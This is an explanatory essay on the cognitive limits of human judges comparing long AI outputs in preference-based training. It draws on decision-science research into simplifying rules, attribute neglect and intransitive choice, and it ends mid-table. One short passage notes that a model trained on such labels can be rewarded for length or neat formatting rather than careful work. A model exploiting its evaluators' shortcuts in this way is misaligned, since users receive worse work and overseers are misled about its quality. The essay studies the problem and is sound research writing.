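# Human cognitive limits and preference feedback on long, complex AI outputs

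## What a person is asked to do when comparing two AI outputs

Preference feedback is a method of training AI models on human judgments. A person reads two outputs that a model wrote for the same request and records which one is better. Developers collect thousands of these judgments and use them to train the model to produce outputs that people prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers also use these comparisons to rank finished models.

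The person who compares the two outputs is called the judge. Some developers use another AI model instead, called a model judge. The recorded answer, usually "A is better" or "B is better", is called the label.

Comparing outputs is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes an output good. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual reasoning that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good answer. This is plausible for a two-paragraph reply about cooking, but less obvious for two forty-page reports on a market the judge has never studied.

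### From a comparison to a trained model

A model produces two outputs for a prompt, the request that a user might type, and the judge reads both and chooses the better one. In some interfaces, the judge also rates how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties, but developers often reduce these ratings to a two-way label before training. The label is only relative, so the judge may choose an output that is wrong because the other is worse.

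Developers then train a reward model on the labels. This is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single numerical score. Training adjusts it until the outputs that judges chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The developer then trains the original model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the labels directly. A reward model trained on 50,000 comparisons may score millions of outputs that nobody has read, and its scores probably won't reflect attributes that the judges consistently missed.

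Labels are also expensive. Lambert estimates that a fairly small contract with a data vendor, lasting about six weeks, costs roughly $500,000. Someone with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between buying more labels and buying better ones.

### How labels become scores

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that meet in pairs. If outputs A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a judge picks A is

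P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where e is about 2.718. Put another way, the odds of choosing A are e raised to the power of the score difference. Suppose 100 judges compare the same pair and 75 choose A. The odds are 3 to 1, and the difference that produces them is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Had 90 judges chosen A, the difference would be 2.20. Only the difference matters, as Lambert points out: scores of 1.10 and 0 lead to the same prediction as scores of 6.10 and 5.

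To fit the reward model, the training software calculates the probability that the model's current scores give to the choice recorded in each label. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.29 for a choice given 75% and 1.39 for one given 25%. The software then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty. Most pairs have only one label or a few, so the reward model has to use labels on similar pairs to estimate how judges would split.

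If the judges split 50 to 50, the formula treats the two outputs as equally good and sets the score difference to zero. The outputs may be equally good, but judges can also split evenly because half care most about accuracy and half about clarity, or because nobody could tell the outputs apart and everybody guessed. An even split can also occur when one report contains an invented figure that no judge noticed and the two are otherwise equal. The reward model gets a difference of zero in all these cases.

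### What people now compare

Early RLHF interfaces showed the judge two chat replies, but the outputs being compared are now much longer. For *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 360 reports from nine "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write up what they find, and had a reviewer judge 80 pairs. Labels on such reports are already used in training. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared research reports in pairs. At least three judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label.

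Lawyers do a lot of this work. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to assess documents such as an email advising a client on what it may not do between signing and closing a deal. In in-house evaluations at the legal AI company Harvey, lawyers pick one of two outputs and explain their choice, according to de la Roche's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2025).

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of material. Professionals from 44 occupations compared deliverables that included spreadsheets, slide decks and design files, and the average task takes a professional about seven hours to do. In *Timeline-Bench* (2026), 43 professional video editors compared finished edits. Large code changes are also hard to compare, since two versions of a change across dozens of files may both pass the tests and still differ in how easy they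 will be to maintain.

Very few of these judgments can be checked against a known correct answer. Guha (2026) introduces a legal benchmark that ranks responses by expert preference, and writes that much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about its quality.

### The work inside one comparison

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, a study of a redesigned comparison screen, break the task down into the things a judge has to do. With the checking of claims added, which any long factual output needs, the list runs:

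1. Understand the prompt and any documents that came with it.
2. Read both outputs in full.
3. Remember the first output while reading the second.
4. Find the parts of the two outputs that deal with the same point, which usually means going back and forth.
5. Check the claims that matter against a source, a calculation or prior knowledge.
6. Decide how much each difference matters, and turn all of them into one choice.

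Understanding the prompt takes the same effort however long the outputs are. The rest of the work tends to grow with them.

Reading time grows in proportion to length. *Howzat?* (2024), a study in which programming teachers compared hints for students, gives 238 words a minute as the average reading speed for non-fiction. At that speed, reading two 5,000-word reports once takes 42 minutes. When the judge finishes, it has been that long since they read the opening of the first report.

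The work of matching statements between two answers can grow faster than the answers' length. Two answers of 10 statements each offer 100 possible pairings, and two reports of 200 statements each offer 40,000. Nobody checks every pairing, and headings narrow the search, but reports written separately may not cover the same points. Wu and colleagues give the example of a request to assess Japan's elderly consumer market up to 2050. One report models total demand under three scenarios and shows how far the forecast depends on its assumptions. The other divides older people by age, income and living arrangement and looks for business opportunities in each group. The second report has nothing comparable to the first one's scenarios, so the judge has to compare the worth of two different kinds of analysis.

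The time needed to check an output depends on how many claims it makes, and verifying a claim often takes much longer than reading it. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three research reports. A second version of the task took 90 minutes. In that version, the experts also flagged irrelevant passages, rated how well each report covered the question, and checked the citations behind five to eight central claims per report, though a long report makes far more claims than that.

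The weighing a person has to do depends on how many attributes differ between the outputs. An attribute is anything that affects an output's quality and can differ between outputs, such as accuracy or clarity. Longer outputs leave room for more attributes. Wu and colleagues drew up an average of 27.5 criteria per request for judging their reports. Experts also weigh attributes differently. Hwang and colleagues found that one expert's overall rankings mostly matched that expert's own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended heavily on whether citations supported the claims.

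At the end of all this the judge still gives one label, the same size as the label for two short chat replies.

Judges may not read everything they are asked to compare. In *Howzat?*, the average time per comparison rose from 28 seconds when the two hints totalled 100 words to only 46 seconds when they totalled 500. Reading 500 words at average speed takes 126 seconds, so the teachers probably did not read everything. They may have had good reason not to, because the same hints came up repeatedly and a teacher may fairly reject a hint for being too long without finishing it. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues could spend up to 20 minutes on an evaluation, but their median time for a pair of legal documents was 1.92 minutes. In *GDPval*, experts who were seeing a task for the first time spent 109 minutes on average. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but anyone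 collecting preferences cannot assume that judges will spend as much time as the material requires.

Some collectors of preference data set a minimum time for each comparison. *Timeline-Bench* unlocks the answer buttons only after both videos have played to the end at normal speed. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), where evaluators compared two answers to a clinical question, excluded ratings that took less than 10 seconds. Such rules address whether evaluators read the outputs, or at least were exposed to them, but don't help evaluators remember, match or weigh what the outputs contain.

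### Random error, shared error and the ceiling

From here on, the intended standard is the evaluation a judge would reach after taking in everything relevant, and a label is an error if it differs from the choice the judge would then have made. Two lawyers who have each taken in everything relevant may still prefer different memos as a matter of taste, and the collector then has to decide whose standard the labels should match.

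Some errors are random, as when a judge loses concentration, misreads a table or clicks the wrong button. The next judge's slip may well go the other way, so with enough judges these errors cancel out. Other errors are shared and push most judges in the same direction. If the flaw in a report is in an appendix that hardly anyone opens, most of the judges added to the panel will miss it too.

Adding judges to a majority vote makes it more accurate only if each judge is more likely than not to pick the better output. Suppose 25 people judge one pair independently, so that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If each has a 60% chance of picking the better output, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, because something about the pair misleads people slightly more often than not, the majority is right only about 31% of the time, which is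 worse than asking one judge. With 101 judges, the figures are about 98% and 16%. With three, a common panel size in practice, they are about 65% and 43%.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that combining labels recovers the true signal when disagreement is mostly random error. For this to hold, judges must share an understanding of what they are evaluating and have stable views about it, and the interface must not distort their answers. The paper argues that these conditions often fail, especially for value-laden questions.

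In the legal study, Yang and colleagues generated documents at three quality levels. Individual judgments favoured the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Pooling about 17 judgments for each pairing of levels on each task produced rankings that closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 out of a possible 1. However, the better documents were also longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker documents to reverse which one was longer, collected 300 more comparisons, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. They caution that careful legal work may need more words, in which case length is partly a sign of quality. But if the lawyers used length as a shortcut, the pooled rankings came out well because the better documents happened to be longer. On pairs where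 the longer memo is merely padded, the same pooling would make the wrong answer look more certain.

Real collections mix pairs that judges usually get right with pairs they usually get wrong. Suppose that each judge has a 60% chance of choosing the better output on 80 of 100 pairs, and only a 40% chance on the other 20. A single judge gets 56 pairs right on average, and a majority vote of 25 judges gets about 71. Larger panels get closer to 80 but never exceed it, because they are also more likely to choose the worse output on the other 20 pairs. We can call this 80% the ceiling, meaning the limit on accuracy against the intended standard that more labels of the same kind cannot raise. The ceiling can't be worked out from the average accuracy of single judges. If judges had a 56% chance of being right on every pair, their average would be the same but the ceiling would be 100%.

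Agreement between judges does not reveal the ceiling either. Two independent judges who are each wrong nine times in ten on a pair will agree 82% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between their experts, and Hwang and colleagues report 55%. Either figure is consistent with a high or a low ceiling.

Anyone who collects or relies on these labels therefore needs to know which errors judges share, whether they can predict those errors before paying for any labels, and what reduces them. Decision scientists have studied a very similar situation for about sixty years, using apartments and gambles instead of research reports. When options differ in many ways, people rarely work through every difference and instead use simplifying rules that rely on only part of the information.

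## How people choose when options differ in many ways

Suppose a judge is comparing two research reports, and six attributes matter to their quality. Someone has already scored both reports out of 10 on each attribute and weighted the attributes by importance, with weights that add up to 1. One of the attributes, "stated uncertainty", is how openly the writer admits what they do not know.

| Attribute | Weight | Report A | Report B | B's weighted lead |
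| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.35 | 4 | 8 | +1.40 |
| Reasoning | 0.25 | 6 | 7 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.15 | 8 | 6 | −0.30 |
| Stated uncertainty | 0.10 | 3 | 7 | +0.40 |
| Clarity | 0.10 | 8 | 6 | −0.20 |
| Layout | 0.05 | 9 | 5 | −0.20 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 5.65 | 7.00 | +1.35 |

The bottom row comes from the weighted-additive rule. The judge multiplies each score by the attribute's weight, adds up the results for each report and chooses the report with the higher total, here report B. In *Attribute-based choice*, Goh and Stevens (2021) treat this rule as the standard for optimal choice between options with several attributes. It uses all the information and lets a strength on one attribute make up for a weakness on another. Report A is more complete, clearer and better laid out, but those advantages add up to only 0.70, while B's add up to 2.05.

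Adding up the attributes assumes that the value of an improvement on one attribute doesn't depend on the level of the others. In *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, Fischer (1972) gives shoes as a case where this assumption fails, since a left shoe is worth little without a right one. Counting pairs of shoes instead solves the problem, and Fischer thinks adding up suits most choices whose outcomes are certain. It may be harder to redefine the attributes of research reports in this way, because clear writing is worth little if the main figure is wrong. For this example, though, the weighted total can stand in for the intended standard.

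### The simplifying rules

Each of the other rules in the table below skips some of the work.

| Rule | What the judge does | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted-additive | Multiplies scores by weights and adds | B, 7.00 to 5.65 |
| Equal weights | Adds the scores and ignores the weights | B, 39 to 38 |
| Counting wins | Counts the attributes on which each report is better | Tie, 3 to 3 |
| Most important attribute | Compares accuracy and stops | B, 8 to 4 |
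| Elimination by aspects | Drops a report that misses a cut-off, one attribute at a time | Usually B |
| Satisficing | Takes the first report that meets a minimum on every attribute | Depends on the minimum and the reading order |
| Three attributes only | Looks at completeness, clarity and layout | A |

If the reports tie on the most important attribute, the judge moves on to the next most important one. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein call a version of this rule "take-the-best".

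Elimination by aspects comes from a 1972 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, explains it with a car buyer who first rules out every car without automatic transmission, then every car above $4,000, until one car is left. The order of attributes is random, but important ones are more likely to come first. Suppose the judge uses a cut-off of 7 on every attribute. Report A fails on accuracy, reasoning and stated uncertainty, and B fails on completeness, clarity and layout. The attributes that eliminate B have a combined weight of 0.30, so the judge chooses A 30% of the time. With a cut-off of 5, the judge always chooses B, because B never falls below it. Goh and Stevens describe a version without chance, in which the judge starts with the most important attribute. In that version, the judge chooses B with either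 cut-off.

In satisficing, an idea of the economist Herbert Simon, a judge takes the first option that meets a minimum on every attribute, so the order of reading matters. If the minimum is 3, both reports pass, and the judge takes whichever one they read first. If it is 5, the judge takes B. If it is 6, neither report passes, since B scores 5 on layout, and the judge has to lower the minimum or choose some other way.

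Most of these rules lead to B because they give accuracy at least some influence. The judge who looks only at completeness, clarity and layout picks A, however they weigh them, because A is better on all three. This is attribute neglect, which economists call attribute non-attendance. In this example, which attributes the judge considers matters more than how the judge combines the scores.

### Effort and accuracy

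In a 1993 book, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson gave the best-known explanation of why people simplify. They argued that people know several decision rules and choose among them according to the task, weighing accuracy against effort.

One way to measure effort is to count small mental steps. To apply the weighted-additive rule to the two reports, a judge reads 12 scores and 6 weights, does 12 multiplications and 10 additions, and compares the totals, for a total of 41 steps. The equal-weights rule takes 23. Comparing the reports on accuracy alone takes three, if the judge already knows that accuracy matters most.

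Payne, Bettman and Johnson used computer simulations to measure accuracy against the weighted-additive rule. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *Regions of rationality*, report that the results depended on how unequal the weights were and how often one option dominated, meaning that it was at least as good on every attribute and better on some. If one attribute has most of the weight, a person who considers only that attribute loses little accuracy.

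The account also predicts that people will simplify more when thinking becomes harder. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, cites several experiments in which people who were short of time or had a second task relied more on rules that skip some attributes.

In nearly all of this research, reading a score counts as one small step because the experimenter supplies it. A judge of AI outputs has to work out the scores, which takes a glance for layout but may take an hour of checking sources for accuracy. The rule "decide on accuracy" takes three steps in the example, but could take an afternoon with a forty-page report. If judges try to save effort, they will probably decide on attributes they can see without checking anything, which in the example leads them to choose A.

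### The most important attribute counts for more in a choice

Roger Shepard's 1964 chapter on choosing between options with many attributes is one of the starting points of this research. Fischer cites it for the finding that people judging an option as a whole tend to rely on a few attributes and often leave out others that matter. Fischer also notes that random error grows as people try to consider more attributes. Shepard suggested that people may settle a hard choice by "temporarily accepting a special state of mind" in which the weights they give the attributes clearly favour one option. That option may no longer seem the clear winner after they have chosen it.

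Slovic tested how people choose between options they value equally. In one experiment, 101 students saw ten pairs of options, such as two baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs. Each pair had one value missing, which the student filled in to make the two options equally good. Later the student had to choose between them. In 78% of choices, the student picked the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important. If the options really were equal, choices should have split about evenly. A week later, 80% of answers were the same, so the students weren't choosing at random.

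The students may have filled in the missing values badly, so Slovic ran another experiment in which 14 smokers learned to draw curves through combinations of cigarettes and money that they valued equally. Slovic dropped five of them because their curves depended too much on the starting point. Of the other nine, five consistently chose the combination with more money, and a sixth did so in most comparisons. One consistently preferred more cigarettes. These results give weaker support, and they come from a very small group.

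In 1988 Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic established this pattern as the prominence effect. People favour the option that is better on the most important attribute more often when they choose than when they match values. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that this tendency was as strong when people judged how much they preferred an option as when they simply chose one. Rating scales produced results between those of choosing and matching. So asking people "how much better is A?" instead of "which is better?" probably won't avoid the effect.

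The Bradley-Terry model turns a 78–22 split into a score difference of about 1.27. A reward model trained on such labels would learn a clear difference between options that the same people had called equal. It's hard to say which answer is wrong, because the matching task may lead people to underweight the important attribute, or choosing may lead them to overweight it. Anyone collecting preference labels needs to decide which answer is closer to the intended standard.

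The effect does no harm in the example because B is better both on accuracy and overall. But suppose A's accuracy rises from 4 to 7 and its reasoning from 6 to 8. A is now the better report, with a total of 7.20, but a judge who decides on accuracy still picks B. The rule fails when several smaller advantages together outweigh an advantage on the main attribute.

### Attributes that are easy to compare

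In *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974) asked people which of two students would get better college grades. Both students had a score on one shared attribute, such as English skills. Each also had a score on an attribute for which the other had no score, such as quantitative aptitude for one and the need to achieve success for the other. Participants gave an attribute more weight when both students had a score on it. Neither warning participants about this effect nor telling them the correct answers and rewarding accuracy reduced it.

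This result is worrying for anyone who hopes to fix judges' errors with better instructions. It also applies to reports that approach a question differently, like the two analyses of Japan's elderly consumer market that Wu and colleagues describe. Judges can compare the two reports on length, layout and number of citations, but the analyses have little in common. If judges behave like the people in the student experiments, they will give too much weight to the attributes the reports share. The bias may be stronger with reports, because the student task supplied a score for every unique attribute and reports do not.

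The way values are presented affects how easily people can compare them. *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice* (Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood, 2024) reports two online experiments with 954 adults on context effects, in which the other options available change what people prefer. It traces part of the inconsistency in earlier results to the format of the attribute values.

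Christopher Hsee's 1996 work on evaluability concerns attributes that people find hard to judge without a comparison. In one of his examples, one second-hand music dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary were willing to pay more if it was the one that looked new, because they had little idea whether 10,000 entries was a lot. People who saw both were willing to pay more for the one with more entries.

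Comparing outputs in pairs can help judges, who may not know from reading one report whether it handles uncertainty well. But it can also make an unimportant difference seem important. A reader with one report would hardly notice that it cites 60 sources. If the report beside it cites 90, the reader can easily compare the numbers, whether or not the extra 30 sources add anything. Users usually see only one output, so the people collecting feedback may care how good each output is on its own.

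### Choices that go round in a circle

Some simplifying rules produce choices that no set of scores can represent. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied one such rule, called a lexicographic semiorder. A person following it decides by the most important attribute only if the options differ enough on it, and otherwise ignores that attribute and looks at another.

It sounds sensible, particularly if the scores are unreliable. But suppose a judge uses accuracy when two reports differ by more than one point, and otherwise uses clarity:

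| Report | Accuracy | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 6 | 9 |
| Y | 7 | 7 |
| Z | 8 | 5 |

The judge prefers X to Y for its clarity, and Y to Z for the same reason. But Z scores two points higher than X on accuracy, so the judge prefers Z to X. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle, because no three scores can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. If the judge is equally consistent on all three pairs, the model's best fit gives the three reports equal scores.

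Tversky looked for circular choices using five gambles. From the first to the last, the prize fell in steps from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the chance as a black section on a disc, which made small differences hard to notice. Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept eight who seemed likely to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, they compared every pair of gambles 20 times. Six made circular choices, five of them to a statistically significant degree. One student chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time in each neighbouring pair, but only 15% of the time when comparing the first and last gambles.

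In a second experiment, participants chose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected participants, keeping 15 of 36. Choices were circular in about 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with the roughly 20% expected from consistent preferences with random variation. None of the participants realised that their preferences were circular. After hearing the rule explained, one of them called it a reasonable way to choose.

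Later researchers have challenged these findings. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and argues that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences is lacking. Birnbaum (2010) tested lexicographic semiorders with gambles and found that few people's choices fit any version. Tversky chose participants and options likely to produce circular choices, and he was not trying to estimate how common such choices are. So his experiments are better evidence that simplifying can cause circular choices than that judges will often make them.

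Tversky also proved that a person can make circular choices without ignoring anything. Suppose someone compares options one attribute at a time and adds up the advantages and disadvantages. With three or more attributes, this method guarantees consistent choices only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. A judge who considers all six attributes but gives small differences slightly too little weight could still prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

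### Skipping attributes in plain view

A judge may overlook an attribute because it takes work to find. Pachur reviewed experiments that removed this obstacle by showing all the information on the screen. Researchers tested which decision rule best fitted each person's choices. The share of people whose choices best fitted a rule that skips attributes ranged from 0% to 81%.

In one study, customs officers decided which airport passengers to search, using profiles that listed details such as age, flight origin and amount of luggage. Take-the-best fitted the choices of almost two thirds of the officers better than a rule that considers everything. In another study, 44% of participants used take-the-best when they had to remember the information, but only 20% did when they could see it.

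Pachur suspected that the number of attributes explained much of this variation. People can take in about four objects at a glance and have to count beyond that. To test the idea, he asked people to pick the more valuable diamond in each of 120 pairs. Some participants saw four attributes and others saw eight. The screen showed how important each attribute was, and participants had practised until they knew which symbols stood for good and bad values.

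| | Four attributes | Eight attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Experiment 1 (80 people)** | | |
| Used all attributes | 87.5% | 50% |
| Used take-the-best | 12.5% | 45% |
| Median time per choice | 4.5 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| **Experiment 2 (160 people)** | | |
| Used all attributes | 90% | 78.8% |
| Used take-the-best | 1.25% | 10% |
| Median time per choice | 4.4 seconds | 12.0 seconds |

In both experiments, more people simplified when there were more attributes, but the increase was far smaller in the second, where participants had more practice and could take breaks. The pairs with eight attributes were also less suited to telling the rules apart. How much people simplify therefore seems to depend quite a lot on the conditions.

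People who used every attribute applied their rule less reliably when there were more attributes. Pachur estimated that with four attributes, they failed to carry out the rule and in effect guessed in a median of 8% of choices. With eight, the median was 19% in the first experiment and 29% in the second.

Some people can weigh several attributes well even when they have to hurry. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* describes a 2018 experiment by Brusovansky, Glickman and Usher, in which participants chose between job candidates under time pressure, with the experimenters supplying the weights. The weighted-additive rule best described 59% of participants and take-the-best 29%. Those who weighed everything were more accurate and no slower. But the candidates had only three to five attributes, close to the range where Pachur's participants also coped well.

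None of these experiments used more than eight attributes, while Wu and colleagues needed about 27 criteria for long reports, so we can't tell from them how much further judges would simplify. But a person who struggles to combine eight scores shown on a screen is unlikely to combine 27 that they must work out for themselves.

### When simple rules work well

People who simplify can still choose well. Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested rules on 20 real datasets, with questions such as which of two cities has more people. They fitted each rule on one part of the data and tested it on another. Take-the-best was right 71% of the time, equal weights 69%, and multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every attribute, 68%. Regression probably did worse because it estimates many weights from limited data and so fits accidents of the sample, while take-the-best only needs the attributes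 in a good order.

Hogarth and Karelaia work out when simple rules should succeed. Take a judge who compares two outputs on a single attribute and chooses the higher score. If scores and overall quality follow a normal distribution, the chance of choosing the better output is

P(correct) = Φ(ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where *d* is the difference on the attribute in standard deviations, ρ is the correlation between the attribute and overall quality, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. For a difference of one standard deviation, a correlation of 0.8 gives an 83% chance of being right. A correlation of 0.5 gives 66%, and 0.2 gives 56%.

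If the correlation is −0.2, the chance falls to 44%. Hogarth and Karelaia assume that people know which direction is good and would reverse the rule in that case. A judge who mistakes a bad sign for a good one won't reverse the rule, and a larger panel of such judges would do even worse.

The relationships among the attributes matter too. In a simulation by Fasolo, McClelland and Todd that Hogarth and Karelaia describe, a single attribute captured at least 90% of the total value when the weights were unequal. When attributes tended to rise and fall together, equal and unequal weights gave similar results. When a strength on one attribute tended to come with a weakness on another, equal weighting required more attributes. Hogarth and Karelaia similarly concluded from their own tests that sensible rules often lead to the same choice, but that the choice of rule can matter when attributes are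 only weakly related.

AI outputs only sometimes meet these conditions. If one report comes from a much stronger model, it will probably be better on most attributes, and almost any rule will select it. Two reports from the same model, or from two leading models, are more likely to have different strengths. The importance of accuracy helps, but it may not be enough. In the example, accuracy has the largest weight at 0.35, but the other attributes total 0.65 and can together outweigh it.

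Take-the-best also requires a person to know which attribute is the best guide and to be able to tell how each option rates on it. In many of these experiments, participants learned which attribute was best from feedback or from the experimenter. Judges of AI outputs seldom find out whether a label was right. Even if they know that accuracy matters most, they may not have time to check it. The argument for simple rules supports choosing on accuracy, but it offers much less support for choosing on layout because accuracy is too hard to assess.

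Training can also make a once-reliable sign of quality unreliable. Tversky thought simplifying was usually reasonable, but pointed out that it assumes "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". Training a model on judges' labels may break that assumption. If judges treat length or tidy formatting as a sign of careful work, the model is rewarded for these features whether or not the work is careful. Yang and colleagues deliberately reversed the link between length and quality, but optimising a model against the labels could weaken it unintentionally.

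Research on simple rules mostly measures how often one person is right, but shared errors also matter to a developer who pools labels. Suppose 25 judges compare 100 pairs of reports, and the more accurate report is the better one in 80 of them. If every judge chooses by accuracy alone and assesses it correctly, they all get the same 20 pairs wrong, and their majority vote is right on 80. If they instead try to weigh everything, and each has only a 70% chance of being right on any pair, the majority is right on about 98 pairs, provided their mistakes are independent.

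## Predicting which attributes a judge will ignore

For about twenty years, economists have used discrete choice experiments to study which attributes people ignore when choosing. In these surveys, people choose repeatedly between options described by a few attributes. In *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys* (Hess, 2014), 916 rail travellers each made eight choices among three journeys. The journeys differed in fare, travel time, and whether they came with a reserved seat, free wifi and a flexible ticket.

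The researcher chooses the combinations, so a fast train is sometimes cheap and sometimes expensive. This lets the researcher estimate a weight for each attribute from the choices alone, using the Bradley-Terry model extended to three options. Each option's score is a weighted sum of its attributes. Comparing an attribute's weight with the weight on money gives its value in pounds. Hess's travellers valued a reserved seat at £4.25 and wifi at £2.45, on an average fare of £35.

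These estimates assume that everyone considers every attribute. If some travellers ignore wifi, then £2.45 is an average across people who would pay more than that for it and people who would pay nothing.

### Three ways to detect neglect

The simplest method is to ask people. After the eight choices, Hess asked the travellers whether they had ignored the seat, the wifi or the flexible ticket. Only 24% said they had considered all three, and about 66% said they had ignored wifi. But people's choices still depended a little on the attributes they said they had ignored. For example, those who said they had ignored wifi valued it at £1.00, against £5.02 for everyone else. Many people who said they had ignored an attribute seem to have meant that they didn't care much about it.

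The wording of the question may explain part of this. Colombo, Hanley and Christie (2011), in *What are the consequences of ignoring attributes in choice experiments?*, analysed how 441 people chose between British conservation plans with eight attributes. People could say they had considered each attribute always, sometimes or never. "Sometimes" was the most common answer for five of the eight, and no more than 15% chose "never" for any attribute. The weights for people who answered "never" were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Counting "sometimes" as "never" made the combined group appear to care about attributes it had claimed to ignore. This suggests people can report which attributes they ignored if the available answers fit what they did, but so few answered "never" that the study could easily have missed a small weight.

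A second method uses a latent-class model to infer from people's choices which attributes they ignored. The model assumes that people belong to hidden groups, each of which considers a different set of attributes. With three attributes, there are eight possible sets. The table applies the model to the two research reports from the earlier example, using only accuracy, clarity and layout. A 1 means that the group gives the attribute its normal weight, and a 0 means that the group gives it zero weight.

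| Accuracy | Clarity | Layout | B's lead over A | Chance of choosing B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.00 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.20 | 77% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.20 | 77% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.40 | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.40 | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.20 | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The software has no data on which group each person belongs to. It calculates how likely each person's series of choices would be in each group, then searches for the weights and group sizes that best explain all the choices together. The share of people who ignore accuracy is the combined size of the four groups with a 0 in the first column.

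People in the last group ignore everything and in effect guess. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, used a simpler model with only that group and one that considers everything. They estimated that 24% of respondents guessed in a survey about restoring an estuary, and 45% in one about charter fishing trips. Guessing pulls every estimated weight towards zero. Separating out the guessers made the estimated weight on cost 50% larger in the estuary survey and 57% larger in the fishing survey.

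Latent-class models can misclassify a small weight as zero. If half of a panel considers all three attributes in the table and the other half ignores accuracy, about 57% of their labels will favour B. A panel in which everyone gives accuracy a little under half its normal weight would produce the same split. Many choices from each person help to separate the two cases, but *Inferring Attribute Non-Attendance Using Eye Tracking in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper, 2018) cites earlier work showing that models can overstate neglect if they don't allow for differences in what people value. The paper's own model allows for these differences, and in two experiments on consumer products it still indicated that most people used only three or four of six attributes.

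The third method is to record where people look. In *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments* (Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues, 2017), 81 coffee buyers chose between packs that differed in price and four sustainability labels. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. When they required at least two fixations to count a label as considered, between 41% and 56% of people ignored a given label in most of their choices. When they required only one, between 12% and 23% did. The measured rate of neglect therefore depended heavily on the cut-off the researchers chose.

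### Where the methods disagree

Van Loo and colleagues also tested whether an attribute still affected people's choices when they apparently hadn't looked at it. Price did under all six definitions of neglect they tried, and the familiar organic label did under five. People may have seen these in their peripheral vision, or the equipment may have missed a glance. The less familiar labels usually didn't affect the choices of people who hadn't looked at them.

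Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2015), in *Visual attention and attribute attendance in multi-attribute choice experiments*, also found substantial differences between what people said they attended to and where they looked, though each added information about what people valued. Most of their participants looked at most attributes most of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the people in the experiments by Yegoryan and colleagues who used only three or four of six attributes, unless people often look at an attribute and then give it no weight. The studies also differed in their products and participants, so the gap may have other causes.

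Eye tracking is likely to be less informative for AI outputs than for choice experiments. A person who looks at the price in a choice experiment knows the price, but a judge can look at a false revenue figure without learning that it is false. An eye tracker could show whether judges opened an appendix, but not whether those who read it assessed its accuracy.

### Neglect when there is more to consider

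Hindsley and colleagues summarise Petrolia and Hwang's review of 32 articles on attribute neglect. On average, 47% of people considered every attribute, 42% ignored at least one attribute other than cost, and 30% ignored cost. The share who considered every attribute ranged from 6% to 100%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, tested whether the number of attributes explains some of this variation. Participants chose between a conventional medicine, a complementary medicine and neither, for either joint pain or insomnia. Over eight choices, the number of attributes rose from three to eight for half the participants and fell from eight to three for the other half. The eye tracker produced usable data for 32 of the 39 people. An attribute counted as seen if a person's eyes rested on it at least once, for either medicine.

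| Attributes shown | Saw every attribute, joint pain | Saw every attribute, insomnia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 63% | not asked |
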